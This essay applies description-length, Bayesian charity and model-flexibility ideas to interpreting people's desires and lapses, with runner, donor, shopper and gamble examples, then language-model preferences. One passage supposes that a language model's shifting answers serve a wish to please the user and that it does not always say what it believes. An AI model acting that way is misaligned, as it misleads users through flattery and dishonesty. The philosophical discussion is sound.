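Description length gives the interpreter another way to weigh fit against simplicity. As Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, any regularity in data makes a shorter description possible. A one-line program can print 2,500 repetitions of 0001, but a record of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. To compare hypotheses, a statistician adds the bits needed to state each hypothesis to the bits needed to state the data with its help, and chooses the hypothesis with the lowest total. If a hypothesis gives an event a probability of *p*, recording the event takes −log₂ *p* bits, so less likely events take more bits.

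Suppose the neighbour has a record of 100 mornings, on 10 of which the woman stayed in bed. Without any interpretation, he needs one bit to encode each morning, or 100 bits in total.

He first interprets her as wanting to run and slipping one time in ten. Each run has a probability of 0.9 and takes 0.152 bits to encode, while each slip has a probability of 0.1 and takes 3.32 bits. The whole record takes 90 × 0.152 + 10 × 3.32, or about 47 bits.

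His second explanation is that she had a special desire for sleep on each of those ten mornings. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten mornings from a hundred, so he needs about 44 bits to specify which ten. He needs no more bits after that, because under this explanation she always did what she wanted. This saves only 3 bits, and he can't predict when the next special desire will come.

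Now suppose he checks the weather and finds that 12 of the mornings were rainy, and that 9 of the 10 lapses fell on them. If he assumes she dislikes running in the rain, he can use a lapse rate of 9 in 12 for wet mornings and 1 in 88 for dry ones. The wet mornings then take about 10 bits to encode and the dry ones about 8, for a total of 18. The extra assumption adds 4 bits if he picked rain from 16 things that might put a runner off, and the second lapse rate adds a few more. He still saves about 20 bits compared with steady slips, so he has good reason to attribute the dislike of rain to her.

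So far the neighbour has not properly accounted for the lapse rates, which he estimated from the record itself. He can do this with a prequential code, in which he predicts each morning using only the mornings before it. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, use codes of this kind to study neural networks. For the runner, a simple rule sets the probability of a lapse at (lapses so far + 1) / (mornings so far + 2). The table shows the results when he uses this rule, and when he includes the code length needed to state how many mornings are on his list of exceptions.

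| Interpretation | Bits for the record | Bits with the rates or the length of the list included |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to run, slips one time in ten | 47 | 51 |
| Special desire for sleep on ten mornings | 44 | 51 |
| Dislikes running in the rain | 18 | 24, plus 4 for choosing rain |

The special desires no longer save anything. The first two totals are in fact exactly equal, whatever order the lapses came in.

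Suppose the pattern were weaker, with only 3 of the 10 lapses on rainy mornings. Her lapse rate would still be three times as high in the rain (25 per cent against 8 per cent). But treating wet and dry mornings separately would save only about a tenth of a bit by the prequential method, and specifying rain takes 4 bits, so the neighbour should leave rain out for now. If the same proportions held for 1,000 mornings, the saving would grow to about 16 bits and he should include rain. Grünwald stresses that preferring simple models is a strategy for small samples, and that the best choice often becomes more complex as data accumulate. The neighbour can therefore leave a desire out of his interpretation without concluding that she doesn't have it.

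### Exceptions chosen after the fact

Akaike's criterion gives a very different result if the neighbour simply counts parameters. Steady slips need one lapse rate and score 67. Dislike of rain needs two rates and scores 28. Ten special desires count as ten parameters, but they fit the record perfectly, so ln *L* is 0 and the score is 20. Since a lower score is better, he would choose the special desires.

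Counting only ten special desires is a mistake, because the neighbour was prepared to add a special desire on any of the 100 mornings and waited to see where he needed one. Akaike's penalty is about 1.4 bits per parameter, but specifying which ten of the 100 mornings takes about 4.4 bits per morning. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* uses the general formula, in which the code length for picking *d* items out of *m* is the logarithm of the number of ways to pick them. Akaike's reasoning also assumes that plenty of data bear on each parameter, but each special desire rests on a single morning.

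The statistician Ryan Tibshirani examines the same problem in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014), where he asks how many effective parameters a search through candidate models uses. The effective number measures how strongly the fitted values follow the observed ones. If a statistician fits a model with ten terms chosen in advance, the effective number is ten. If she instead starts with 100 unrelated terms, none of which has any real effect, and keeps the ten that fit best, the effective number is more than 40, although the final equation still has ten terms. *Degrees of Freedom* (2023) defines the "search degrees of freedom" as the effective number minus the average number of terms kept.

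The neighbour also had to search for his interpretation of the rainy mornings, but the penalty for that search is small. Even if he had tried a thousand explanations before he thought of rain, the penalty would rise only from 4 bits to 10. It would be close to zero if he had heard her complain about wet shoes and guessed that she disliked rain before he opened his notebook. Philosophers of science draw a similar distinction between prediction and accommodation. *State of the field*, a survey of work on novel prediction, explains that many now ask whether a scientist used the evidence to build the theory. On this view, the theory predicted the evidence if she didn't use it, even if it was already available; otherwise she merely accommodated it.

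Counting parameters can also mislead when nobody has searched for exceptions. Williamson points out that a sine wave has only three parameters, yet at a high enough frequency it can fit all sorts of data that show no sign of waves. If the same points also lie on a simple cubic curve, which has four parameters, scientists would still think it bizarre to prefer the wave. Grünwald describes an experiment with two formulas, Fechner's and Stevens's, for how bright a light seems at a given intensity. Each has two parameters. Researchers generated many samples of four points from Fechner's formula, with some random noise, and fitted both formulas to each sample. Stevens's formula can fit more patterns, so it fitted better in 67 per cent of cases even though the data came from Fechner's.

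Explanations of behaviour differ in the same way. "She oversleeps after working past midnight" and "she oversleeps when she is stressed" each add one condition. But once the neighbour knows that she stayed in bed, he can find signs of stress on nearly any evening. Unless he decides beforehand what counts as stress, the stress explanation is much more flexible and should get a larger penalty.

### Too many reasons and too many errors

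A neighbour determined to see the runner as reasonable might find a different reason for every lapse, such as a sore heel one morning and a birthday another. This is like dividing outcomes until every choice looks consistent. A neighbour interested in psychology might instead find a different error each time, blaming one lapse on procrastination and another on overconfidence about how quickly she could dress.

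Explaining each lapse separately is overfitting. If the neighbour picks each explanation from a list of 30, he needs about 4.9 bits per lapse, or 49 bits for all ten. He needs another 51 bits to specify which mornings they were, so the total is about 100, the same number needed to encode the record with no interpretation at all. This total is the same whether the list contains good reasons or well-known biases, so an interpreter who distrusts charity can't avoid overfitting just by attributing more mistakes.

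Charity can help with both problems if the interpreter treats it as a prior, a set of probabilities assigned before seeing the evidence. A hypothesis with a prior probability of *p* can be described in about −log₂ *p* bits, so each further bit halves the probability. A charitable interpreter gives short descriptions to familiar, fairly steady desires and to ordinary lapses such as forgetting or oversleeping. He gives long descriptions to desires that come and go for no reason and to errors that occur only on the third Tuesday of the month. He can still attribute these, but only if they explain enough behaviour to justify the extra length.

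Suppose the neighbour initially thinks that people fail to act on a settled habit about one time in ten, and gives this opinion the same weight as 20 mornings of evidence. If the runner oversleeps on one of the first three mornings, the best-fitting lapse rate is 33 per cent, but the neighbour's estimate is (2 + 1) / (20 + 3), or 13 per cent. If she oversleeps on 40 of the first 100, the best-fitting rate is 40 per cent and his estimate is 42/120, or 35 per cent. His charity affects the estimate less as he learns more about her.

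A prior of this kind can assume, as Lewis does, that people are near enough to rational. It can't require us to interpret them as being as rational as possible, because that would favour inventing a special desire to explain away each mistake.

*The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that an interpreter can rely on simplicity alone, without asking what people are like. A theorem in machine learning shows that all methods of learning do equally badly when averaged over every possible rule that might lie behind the data, so any successful method has to favour some hypotheses before seeing the data. Keinath-Esmail and Louis argue that favouring simple hypotheses is a convenient way to do this when little else is known, but gives no reason to think those hypotheses true. They quote the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who wrote in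 1978 that "[n]o logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility".

An interpreter has usually met other people, and what he knows about them is a good reason to use charity as well as simplicity. But, as Thagard and Nisbett would insist, he should change his prior if people turn out to forget appointments more often than he supposed.

### Where interpretation differs from curve fitting

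The neighbour's calculation gave him good reason to think that rain affects whether the runner goes out but, like the earlier rule about late nights, it doesn't show what she wants. She may dislike getting wet, sleep through her alarm because wet mornings are dark, or wake up wanting to run and give in to the comfort of a warm bed. All three interpretations give the same chances of a missed run, 9 in 12 on wet mornings and 1 in 88 on dry ones, so the record takes 18 bits to encode under each. Another thousand mornings of the same kind would not help him tell them apart. Machine learning researchers have proved a more general result about how hard it is to tell goals from errors by observing behaviour.

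The neighbour needs other kinds of evidence to choose between these interpretations. If she dislikes the rain, she probably also takes the bus on wet days and pays extra for a good waterproof jacket. If these choices all suggest about the same strength of dislike, they support that interpretation more than a close fit to the mornings alone would. If she sleeps through the alarm, she should be grateful when a friend rings the doorbell on a wet morning. He could also ask her what she would choose with a clear head. She might say that she does hate the rain but wishes it didn't put her off, which would matter to anyone deciding whether to ring the bell.

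An interpreter has to answer these questions, but someone who is only fitting a curve does not. Buchak observes that descriptive theorists generally want simple models of people's preferences, whereas interpretive theorists need their account of the options to be only as simple as the agent's own psychology. If the runner weighs the rain, the state of her heel and whose birthday it is, an interpretation that leaves out two of these is wrong about her, even if it predicts better because the neighbour has too little data to estimate their effects.

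A mistake is also different from noise. According to Grünwald, Jorma Rissanen, who did most to develop the description length method, defined noise as the bits that remain once the model is given, so what counts as noise depends on the model. Dennett took a related view of noisy patterns in behaviour. On the first interpretation, the neighbour treats all ten lapses as noise. When he adds rain, most of them become part of the pattern, though nothing about the woman has changed. A count of leftover bits can't show whether she failed to do what she wanted. She may have had an excellent reason, unknown to him, for a lapse that his model doesn't explain, and a lapse that he can predict perfectly may still be a mistake, as in the earlier example of the Mondays.

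Simplicity also depends on the interpreter's language. The neighbour could invent the word "heavy" for exactly the ten mornings she stayed in bed. "She dislikes running on heavy mornings" is then as short as "she dislikes running in the rain", and it fits the record perfectly. The trick is easy to spot because he would need 44 bits to define the word. But a neighbour who had grown up with the word would not notice the extra bits.

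Grünwald offers two defences against this problem. One is a theorem that the shortest descriptions of any data in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by no more than a constant that doesn't depend on the data, so the choice of language matters little when there are enough data. This helps little with a record of 100 mornings, because the constant may be longer than the whole record. The other is a refined version of the method, which measures how many distinguishable patterns a model can fit and so doesn't rely on an arbitrary code for each hypothesis. In its basic form, however, it applies only to a finite number of well-behaved models. Somebody still has to decide which models to compare, as the neighbour does when he considers rain and ignores heaviness.

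The philosopher John Norton argues in *Simplicity as a Surrogate* that good appeals to simplicity always rely on background facts like these. For example, we use what we know about birds to interpret footprints on a beach. If we see a single line of footprints, we assume that one bird made it, which is simpler than two one-legged birds hopping in step. But if tracks criss-cross the whole beach, we assume that there were many birds, even though one bird would be simpler. The neighbour likewise prefers rain to heaviness because he knows that rain bothers people. Lewis's ban on gerrymandered contents serves much the same purpose. Since it is a rule about what people can sensibly believe and want, the neighbour is already using some charity when he chooses his vocabulary.

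### A donor who likes to be seen

In the runner's case, charity and simplicity both count against the special desires, but they can also conflict. Suppose a man gives money to help the poor, but only small amounts, usually in front of his colleagues, and to charities that do little good.

One interpretation is that he wants the poor to be better off. An interpreter then has to explain separately why he gives so little, why he gives in public and why he chooses such poor charities. Perhaps he worries about his own bills, only remembers to give when someone passes round an envelope, and has never thought to compare charities. The other interpretation is that he wants his colleagues, and himself, to believe that he cares about the poor. That one desire explains all three facts. Small gifts are enough to create that impression, they work best in public, and it doesn't matter much what happens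 to the money.

The second interpretation is simpler. It is less charitable about his motives but more charitable about his competence, since under it he gets what he wants at a low price. An interpreter who only tries to see people's actions as serving their desires would therefore choose it, while one who follows Williams in making people out to be as moral as possible would lean towards the first. If both fit his gifts equally well, many people would choose the simpler one and conclude that he doesn't really care about the poor.

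That conclusion may be too quick. Most people worry about money, forget things until somebody reminds them, and don't read reports on charities. An interpreter with a sensible prior about people would expect some of these failings in anyone, so the three excuses add few bits to his explanation of this man's behaviour. A single wish for approval may also be too simple an explanation, because people usually have several motives. The man may care somewhat about the poor and rather more about his reputation.

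The second interpretation is also more flexible than it first appears. If the man only wanted to impress his colleagues, he would have no reason to give in secret. But he supposedly also wants to impress himself, and a secret gift would do that well. An interpreter who uses this part of the desire only when he needs it can explain both public and secret gifts, so he should count the extra flexibility against this interpretation.

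More evidence could separate the two interpretations. If the man learns privately that his usual charity wastes its money and moves his donation to a better one that nobody at work has heard of, a desire to help the poor easily explains the switch. If he only wants to look and feel generous, the interpreter has to add that he can no longer feel generous about money he knows is wasted. With that addition, the less charitable interpretation is no longer much simpler than the other.

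## Testing charitable and flexible models on recorded choices

The runner's neighbour had a hundred mornings of one person's behaviour to explain, whereas economists and psychologists have purchase records from thousands of households and choices between thousands of gambles. They can use these data to check how often a charitable model fits real people, but they also need to know whether it would have fitted equally well if people had behaved quite differently.

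### Purchases that one ranking could explain

A revealed preference test checks whether someone's purchases could have come from a single, stable ranking of everything she might buy. Suppose a shopper spends $10 a week on apples and pears. In the first week apples cost $1 and pears $2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 pears. In the second week apples cost $2 and pears $1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 pears. In each week she could have bought the other week's basket for only $8, so her first choice implies that she prefers the first basket and her second choice implies that she prefers the second. If she prefers more fruit to less, no stable ranking fits both choices.

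*Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) explains how economists extend this idea to longer records. A condition called GARP, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, rules out contradictions like the shopper's, including those that run through a chain of several baskets. The economist Sydney Afriat proved the central theorem in 1967. In its modern form, a record of prices and purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function, on which more is always better, explains every purchase in it. Economists can therefore test a record without assuming a formula for the utility function or allowing for errors. If a shopper's record passes, an interpreter can be as charitable as possible and say that the shopper always bought what she most wanted and never changed her mind.

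A shopper who fails the consistency test may still be nearly consistent. Afriat proposed measuring the size of a failure by the smallest share of her budget that she must have wasted. The woman with the apples and pears wasted $2 of her $10 each week, or 20 per cent. Someone who wasted a few cents would easily meet Lewis's standard of near-enough rationality.

Passing the test doesn't establish exactly what the shopper wants, because many rankings usually fit the same record. Crawford and De Rock show that an economist can only put bounds on which baskets the shopper finds equally good. The bounds tighten as she makes more purchases at different prices. The test is worthless if the economist has no prices, or no quantities, for one of the goods, because some values for the missing figures will always make the purchases consistent, so no shopper can fail. An interpreter who explains odd purchases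 by some unrecorded good is in the same position as the neighbour with his list of special desires for sleep.

### Subtracting the passes that mean little

Even with complete records, a shopper may pass because the test is easy. Another shopper might spend $10 a week on the same fruit at the same prices, but divide the money at random and be able to buy fractions of a fruit. She contradicts herself only if she buys more than 3⅓ pears in the week when pears are expensive and more than 3⅓ apples in the week when apples are expensive. She can afford at most 5 of the expensive fruit, so each has a probability of 1/3, and both happen with a probability of 1/9. She therefore passes eight times out of nine without having any preferences.

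The German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a simple correction in work published in 1983 and 1991. Let *r* be the share of observed records that pass and *a*, the area, be the share of all possible records that would pass. His measure of predictive success is

*m* = *r* − *a*.

If 95 per cent of real shoppers pass the test with the apples and pears, *m* is 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06. A theory that only 60 per cent of people satisfy would score better, at 0.40, if random behaviour satisfied it 20 per cent of the time.

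The test is even easier to pass when incomes change and prices don't. If the shopper has $20 to spend in the second week at the first week's prices, and spends it all, her new basket is one she could not have afforded before. She cannot contradict herself, so *a* is 1 and *m* cannot be above 0. Household budgets often change this way, because incomes tend to move more than relative prices. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, applied Selten's measure to a large panel of Spanish consumers. Pass rates were high, but this was weak evidence about the consumers, because almost any purchases would have passed. Beatty and Crawford concluded that using the measure can radically change economists' assessment of how well their theory performs.

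*Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) reviews Selten's reasons for subtracting the area instead of dividing by it. The score should rise with the pass rate and fall with the area, and a theory that allows everything should do no better than one that allows nothing. Selten also asked which theory each formula would favour if we knew how often every outcome occurs. Dividing *r* by *a* favours a theory that allows only the most common outcome, whereas subtracting favours one that allows exactly the outcomes that are more common than average, which seems a more useful aim.

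The measure also penalises redescribing outcomes so that more choices count as consistent. When staying home is a single outcome, six of the eight possible records of Maurice's holiday choices are consistent, so the theory scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 if everyone is consistent. If every outcome includes the rejected alternative, all eight records are consistent and the score falls to 1 − 1 = 0.

Selten's formula treats all failures alike, however, and doesn't apply naturally to models in which people choose with some randomness. Cueva therefore replaces it with a measure based on description length. If a theory allows *A* of *I* possible outcomes, its compression gain is

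*g* = *r* − log(*A* + (*I* − *A*)/*I*) / log *I*.

This is the proportion by which the theory shortens a record compared with a code that gives every outcome the same length. Suppose 85 per cent of people in Maurice's position choose consistently. Selten's measure is 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10, but *g* is 0.85 − 0.88 = −0.03, so the record would be slightly shorter without the theory. Cueva found the same pattern in data from a two-player game in which each player could cooperate or defect. The best theory that simply allowed or forbade outcomes had positive predictive success but lengthened the description. Only models in which people usually, but not always, choose what they want more shortened it. A theory that allows for some error can therefore be more economical as well as more realistic.

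Economists also have to decide what counts as behaviour without preferences. The usual benchmark is a shopper who divides her budget uniformly at random, but it is easy to beat because even careless shoppers rarely spend a whole week's budget on one minor item. Some researchers instead draw random baskets from what other people actually bought. The usual test treats a shopper as rational until her choices contradict each other. *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) instead assumes that she behaves randomly, and credits her with approximate rationality only if her record gives good reason to reject that assumption. The difference matters most for short records, which a charitable economist would accept as rational even though a sceptical one would call them uninformative.

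### Completeness and restrictiveness

Selten's area works badly for theories that predict a number, such as the guaranteed sum that someone finds as good as a gamble. A formula with a few adjustable parameters matches almost none of the conceivable records exactly, so its area is 0, even if it can come very close to all of them. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, deal with this by measuring how closely a model fits both real and made-up data.

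Completeness is the share of the predictable variation that a model captures:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error).

Fudenberg and colleagues used 8,906 answers from an experiment in which people said what sure sum they considered equal in value to each of 25 gambles with two possible prizes. The baseline prediction, that people value a gamble at its average payout, had a mean squared error of 98.32. To find the lowest achievable error, they predicted a separate number for each gamble. The error was still 61.87 because people gave different answers about the same gamble. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to describe real choices, had an error of 63.75. Its completeness, the share of the achievable reduction in error that it captured, was therefore (98.32 − 63.75) / (98.32 − 61.87) = 0.95.

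In the version they tested, a gamble that pays *x* with probability *p* and a smaller prize *y* otherwise has the value

*w*(*p*) × *x*^α + (1 − *w*(*p*)) × *y*^α, where *w*(*p*) = η*p*^γ / (η*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ).

The parameter α controls how quickly extra money loses its appeal, while γ and η control how far the weight on a prize departs from its probability. For instance, with γ = 0.5 and η = 1, a 10 per cent chance gets a weight of 25 per cent and a 90 per cent chance gets 75 per cent. When γ and η are both 1, the weights equal the probabilities and the model is expected utility.

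Restrictiveness measures how badly a model fits randomly generated data. Fudenberg and colleagues generated 100 random sets of valuations of gambles, keeping only those in which each valuation lay between the gamble's two prizes and a clearly better gamble never had a lower value. They fitted each model to every set, divided its error by the baseline's, and averaged the results. A model that fits every set perfectly scores 0, and one that does no better than the baseline scores 1.

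| Model | Adjustable parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | α | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Prospect theory, one weighting parameter | α, γ | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Prospect theory, weighting only | γ, η | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Prospect theory, full version | α, γ, η | 0.95 | 0.29 |

The full version of prospect theory captures 95 per cent of the predictable variation in real answers, but also 71 per cent on average when the answers are random. Much of its success therefore comes from flexibility, even though it has only three parameters. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that it contains some, but not much, structure beyond the rule that people prefer better gambles. Its restrictiveness score is higher, at 0.50, when gambles have three possible prizes, so a good fit there would be more impressive.

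Expected utility has the opposite problem. It rules out a great deal, but it captures 18 per cent of the variation in real answers and, on average, 19 per cent in random ones. The comparison is rough, because the figure for real answers has a standard error of 8 percentage points. Still, an interpreter who treats people as expected utility maximisers with this kind of utility function fits their real answers about as well as they would fit random ones.

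Counting parameters also misleads when comparing the two versions of prospect theory that have two parameters. The version whose parameters both adjust the weights is more restrictive and more complete than the version with only one weighting parameter. Adding α to the weights-only version raises completeness by just 0.04 and lowers restrictiveness by 0.20, which seems a poor trade-off.

We can't tell from either measure how to interpret the weights. Someone who gives a 90 per cent chance a weight of 75 per cent may be misjudging the odds or, as in Buchak's theory, be wary of gambling. Both measures have the same values in either case.

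A completeness of 0.95 also refers to predicting the average answer to each gamble. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) emphasises that the measure depends on the data and on which features the predictor may use. If the researchers also used facts about who was answering, the lowest achievable error would probably fall well below 61.87, and a model with the same parameters for everyone would look much less complete. This matters more to an interpreter, who usually wants to understand one person, than to an economist who is content to predict the average.

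### A consistent person who looks biased

Excess flexibility can make an interpreter uncharitable by accident. Cueva shows this with two models of risky choice, each with two parameters. In the expected utility model, the utility of a prize *x* is (ω + *x*)^α, where ω represents existing wealth. In the other model, a version of a theory by the economist Menahem Yaari, every dollar is worth the same and two parameters distort the probabilities. Cueva simulated 10,000 sets of answers from each model, with random noise, and checked how often different criteria identified the model that had produced them.

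When the answers came from expected utility maximisers, Akaike's criterion selected expected utility only 48 per cent of the time. In the other 52 per cent of cases, a researcher relying on it would have wrongly concluded that a consistent person was distorting probabilities. Testing the models on answers held back from the fitting was right 68 per cent of the time. Both methods were right more than 99 per cent of the time when the answers came from someone who distorted probabilities.

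The errors run in one direction because the parameters do different amounts of work. Wealth and α both change how sharply utility curves, so they largely duplicate each other. In Yaari's theory one parameter changes the shape of the weighting curve and the other its height, which lets the model follow the noise in an expected utility maximiser's answers. Cueva's remedy is the refined description length method, with the penalty

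complexity = ln Σ (highest probability the model can give to data set *y*),

where the sum covers every data set *y* that the experiment could have produced. A model that can fit many different data sets well has a large sum. The penalty was 1.88 for expected utility and 5.12 for Yaari's theory, a difference of about 4.7 bits, and with it the method found the right model 99 per cent of the time in both cases.

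The size of the penalty depends on the experiment. If all the prizes are similar, changing the curve of the utility function hardly affects the predictions, so a model that relies on that curve has little room to fit noise. The same is true of a model that relies on probability weights if all the probabilities are similar. A researcher who sets the penalty by counting parameters can therefore find that people distort probabilities, or that they don't, partly because of which gambles were on offer. When Cueva applied the method to the experiment that Fudenberg and colleagues used, it favoured simple probability weighting over fuller versions of prospect theory. This agrees with the table and suggests that flexibility alone doesn't explain why probability weighting fits well.

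Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, argues that fitting the parameters afresh misrepresents how researchers use a theory. Researchers who know the literature on prospect theory already expect probability weights of a certain shape and a nearly straight utility curve. Einsiedler drew parameter values from the distribution in earlier studies and made predictions without fitting anything to the new answers. Prospect theory kept 66 per cent of the completeness it has with its best-fitting values, and expected utility kept 85 per cent. A theory in which people give extra weight to disappointing results kept only 3 per cent.

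Expected utility kept the larger share, but of a much smaller amount. With these expectations in place, prospect theory was no longer especially flexible. It ruled out about as much as the theory of disappointment and predicted far better, so no rival beat it on either measure. The trade-off between flexibility and fit that appears when researchers compare the formulas alone was no longer present.

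Einsiedler's method resembles the neighbour's use of charity as a prior, but the neighbour expected ordinary desires and occasional lapses, while a researcher who knows the literature on risky choice would expect departures from expected utility. If charity means expecting others to be like people we have already observed, it need not favour expected utility.

### Predicting choices with machine learning

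Researchers can also drop most of the theory and train a model on a very large set of choices. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices on roughly 10,000 pairs of gambles, the largest experiment of its kind at the time. They used these choices to train artificial neural networks. Such networks can approximate almost any pattern, but the researchers constrained some of them to follow a psychological theory.

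*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a comparison of two neural networks. One had to use the expected utility formula but could learn a utility function of any shape. The other had to use the prospect theory formula but could learn any utility function and any probability weighting function. Because neither was tied to a particular curve, comparing them showed how much predictive accuracy came from probability weighting. The prospect theory network predicted new choices slightly better, and it also beat versions of prospect theory that used the usual formulas for these functions.

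Networks with fewer constraints did even better, and Peterson and colleagues used them to find a more accurate model that people could still understand. In this model, a person's utility and weighting functions depend on the pair of gambles she faces. This is awkward for an interpreter, because a person whose utilities change with the options may have no single set of desires behind her choices. She might instead have steady desires and use different shortcuts for different problems. Liang argues against judging such models by accuracy alone, and suggests measuring how much restrictiveness they give up.

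The ideal predictor on Fudenberg and colleagues' measure is a table of the average answer for each gamble. With enough answers about each gamble, a researcher can use the table to reach a completeness of 1. The table is not a theory, since it attributes no beliefs or desires to anyone, and it is useless for a gamble that isn't in it. Liang reports work by Isaiah Andrews and others that found a milder version of this weakness in machine learning. Flexible algorithms predicted better than economic models on data like those they had learned from, but worse when applied to a different set of data. The economic models had the advantage exactly when the new data contained different gambles.

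An accurate predictor can still help interpreters find something they have missed. Liang describes a study, conducted with Drew Fudenberg, of how people play unfamiliar games. A simple model assumed that each player expects the opponent to move at random and chooses the best reply. An algorithm predicted the players' moves better, so the researchers looked at the games where only the algorithm was right and noticed that players were avoiding risky moves. When they added risk aversion to the simple model, it predicted as well as the algorithm and continued to do well in new games.

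Other discoveries of this kind don't point to a desire. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan trained an algorithm to predict from mugshots which defendants judges would detain before trial, and used it to find that judges were more likely to release defendants who looked well groomed or had heavier faces. Judges may want to make good decisions but sometimes be misled by their impressions of a face. This charitable interpretation fits the pattern as closely as the conclusion that judges want heavy-faced defendants to go free, which few people would draw.

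The dispute about how much a prediction explains is sharpest for Centaur, a model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) introduced and published in *Nature* the following year. They took the language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, each written out in words. Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of the training data better than specialised psychological models did. It also predicted choices well when the cover story or task changed, which a lookup table could not do.

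Binz and colleagues proposed Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur performs remarkably well but raises theoretical concerns about this claim, which assumes that similar behaviour is a sign of similar underlying mechanisms. The runner's case supports that concern, since a system could predict every missed run without showing whether she dislikes rain or sleeps through her alarm.

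Success on new participants rules out simple overfitting but doesn't measure restrictiveness. A network as large as Centaur could presumably learn to predict people with very different habits just as well, so its accuracy alone doesn't show which possible minds it couldn't fit. Its ability to handle altered tasks is better evidence that it has learned something general. Researchers would still have to work out what it has learned to turn that into an interpretation, as Fudenberg and Liang did when they noticed the players' caution.

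### Utilities for language models

An interpreter can also treat a language model as the agent, by asking it to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitting a utility to each one. With *n* outcomes there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and the share of possible answer sheets that fit a single ranking is

*n*! / 2^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

For three outcomes this is 0.75, as it was for Maurice. For five it is about 0.12, and for ten roughly one in ten million. A language model that ranks ten outcomes consistently has therefore passed a demanding test by Selten's measure, and its answers are very unlikely to be random.

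Preferences inferred from a model's recorded choices might still fall short of desires. The model could have picked up a common ranking from the text it learned from and repeat it when asked, without the ranking affecting anything else it does. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask what more is needed. For an interpretationist, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. This pattern has to hold across many kinds of action, so an interpreter can't establish it from a questionnaire.

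Goldstein and Levinstein point to some recent evidence for attributing beliefs and desires to language models. Models that write software break a large task into steps, test the results and change the plan when something fails. It is natural to describe this in terms of what they are trying to do and what they take the state of the program to be. However, their goals come from a user's instructions, each session typically starts afresh, and several stages of training may have left a patchwork of tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. The first objection seems the weakest, since an employee can want to finish a job that somebody else gave her.

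Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is potentially the most serious threat. A language model may behave very differently when a question is slightly reworded. If its preference between two outcomes reverses under an equivalent wording, utilities fitted to its first set of answers may describe only how it responds to the first wording.

They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that an instance playing chess wants to win and an instance writing poetry does not care about chess. Like Buchak's proposal that an inconsistent person may be of two minds, this reply needs a natural division. There is one between a chess game and a poem, but not between two conversations that differ only in a synonym, and a theory that allowed a new agent for every phrasing would have an area of 1.

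The other reply is that the model's different answers all serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that the model doesn't always say what it believes. This would be a simpler explanation if the interpreter could predict which answer would please the user. Otherwise he can cite the wish to please after any answer, just as he could explain both public and secret gifts by saying that a donor wanted to impress himself.

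Both replies can be tested if the interpreter decides in advance which wordings count as equivalent. He can then fit utilities to the choices made under some of those wordings and check whether they predict choices under the rest and conduct in longer tasks. Goldstein and Levinstein recommend a similar study, varying the prompts in strategic games to see whether a model's plans persist. They regard the existing evidence as suggestive and leave open whether language models have desires.

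## Why simplicity alone does not separate goals from errors

The runner's neighbour could not tell from his notebook whether she dislikes the rain or sleeps through her alarm, and recording another thousand mornings would not have helped. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove more generally that behaviour alone cannot determine what an agent wants. They argue that adding a preference for simple explanations does not determine it either.

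In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it.

Economists have a parallel method called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why economists estimate people's preferences instead of extrapolating from past behaviour. Denmark had taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past sales contained little evidence about what a lower tax would do. Economists therefore estimated what Danish drivers wanted from their cars. This let them calculate what drivers would buy under other tax rates and whether those drivers would be better off. Rawat and Rust add that many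 reward functions can explain the same behaviour even if the agent is fully rational, an assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann drop.

### A planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person by a reward function *R*, which contains her goals, and a planner *p*, the rule that turns those goals into behaviour. The planner therefore contains all her skill, biases and lapses. Her behaviour, π = *p*(*R*), specifies what she does in every possible situation.

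"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" assumes that the interpreter already knows the agent's whole policy, π. Like Lewis's interpreter, he knows what she would do even in situations that never arise, so if he fails to work something out, the reason is not a shortage of data.

Suppose every morning is either dry or wet, and the runner always runs when it is dry and always stays in bed when it is wet. Each of the five rows in the table pairs a reward function with a planner, and every pair produces exactly this behaviour.

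| Interpretation | Dry: reward for running / bed | Wet: reward for running / bed | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0.8 / 0 | −0.4 / 0 | Takes the higher reward |
| Weak-willed | 0.8 / 0 | 0.8 / 0 | Takes the higher reward when it is dry, but stays in bed when it is wet |
| Double negation | −0.8 / 0 | 0.4 / 0 | Takes the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Runs when it is dry and stays in bed when it is wet, whatever the rewards |
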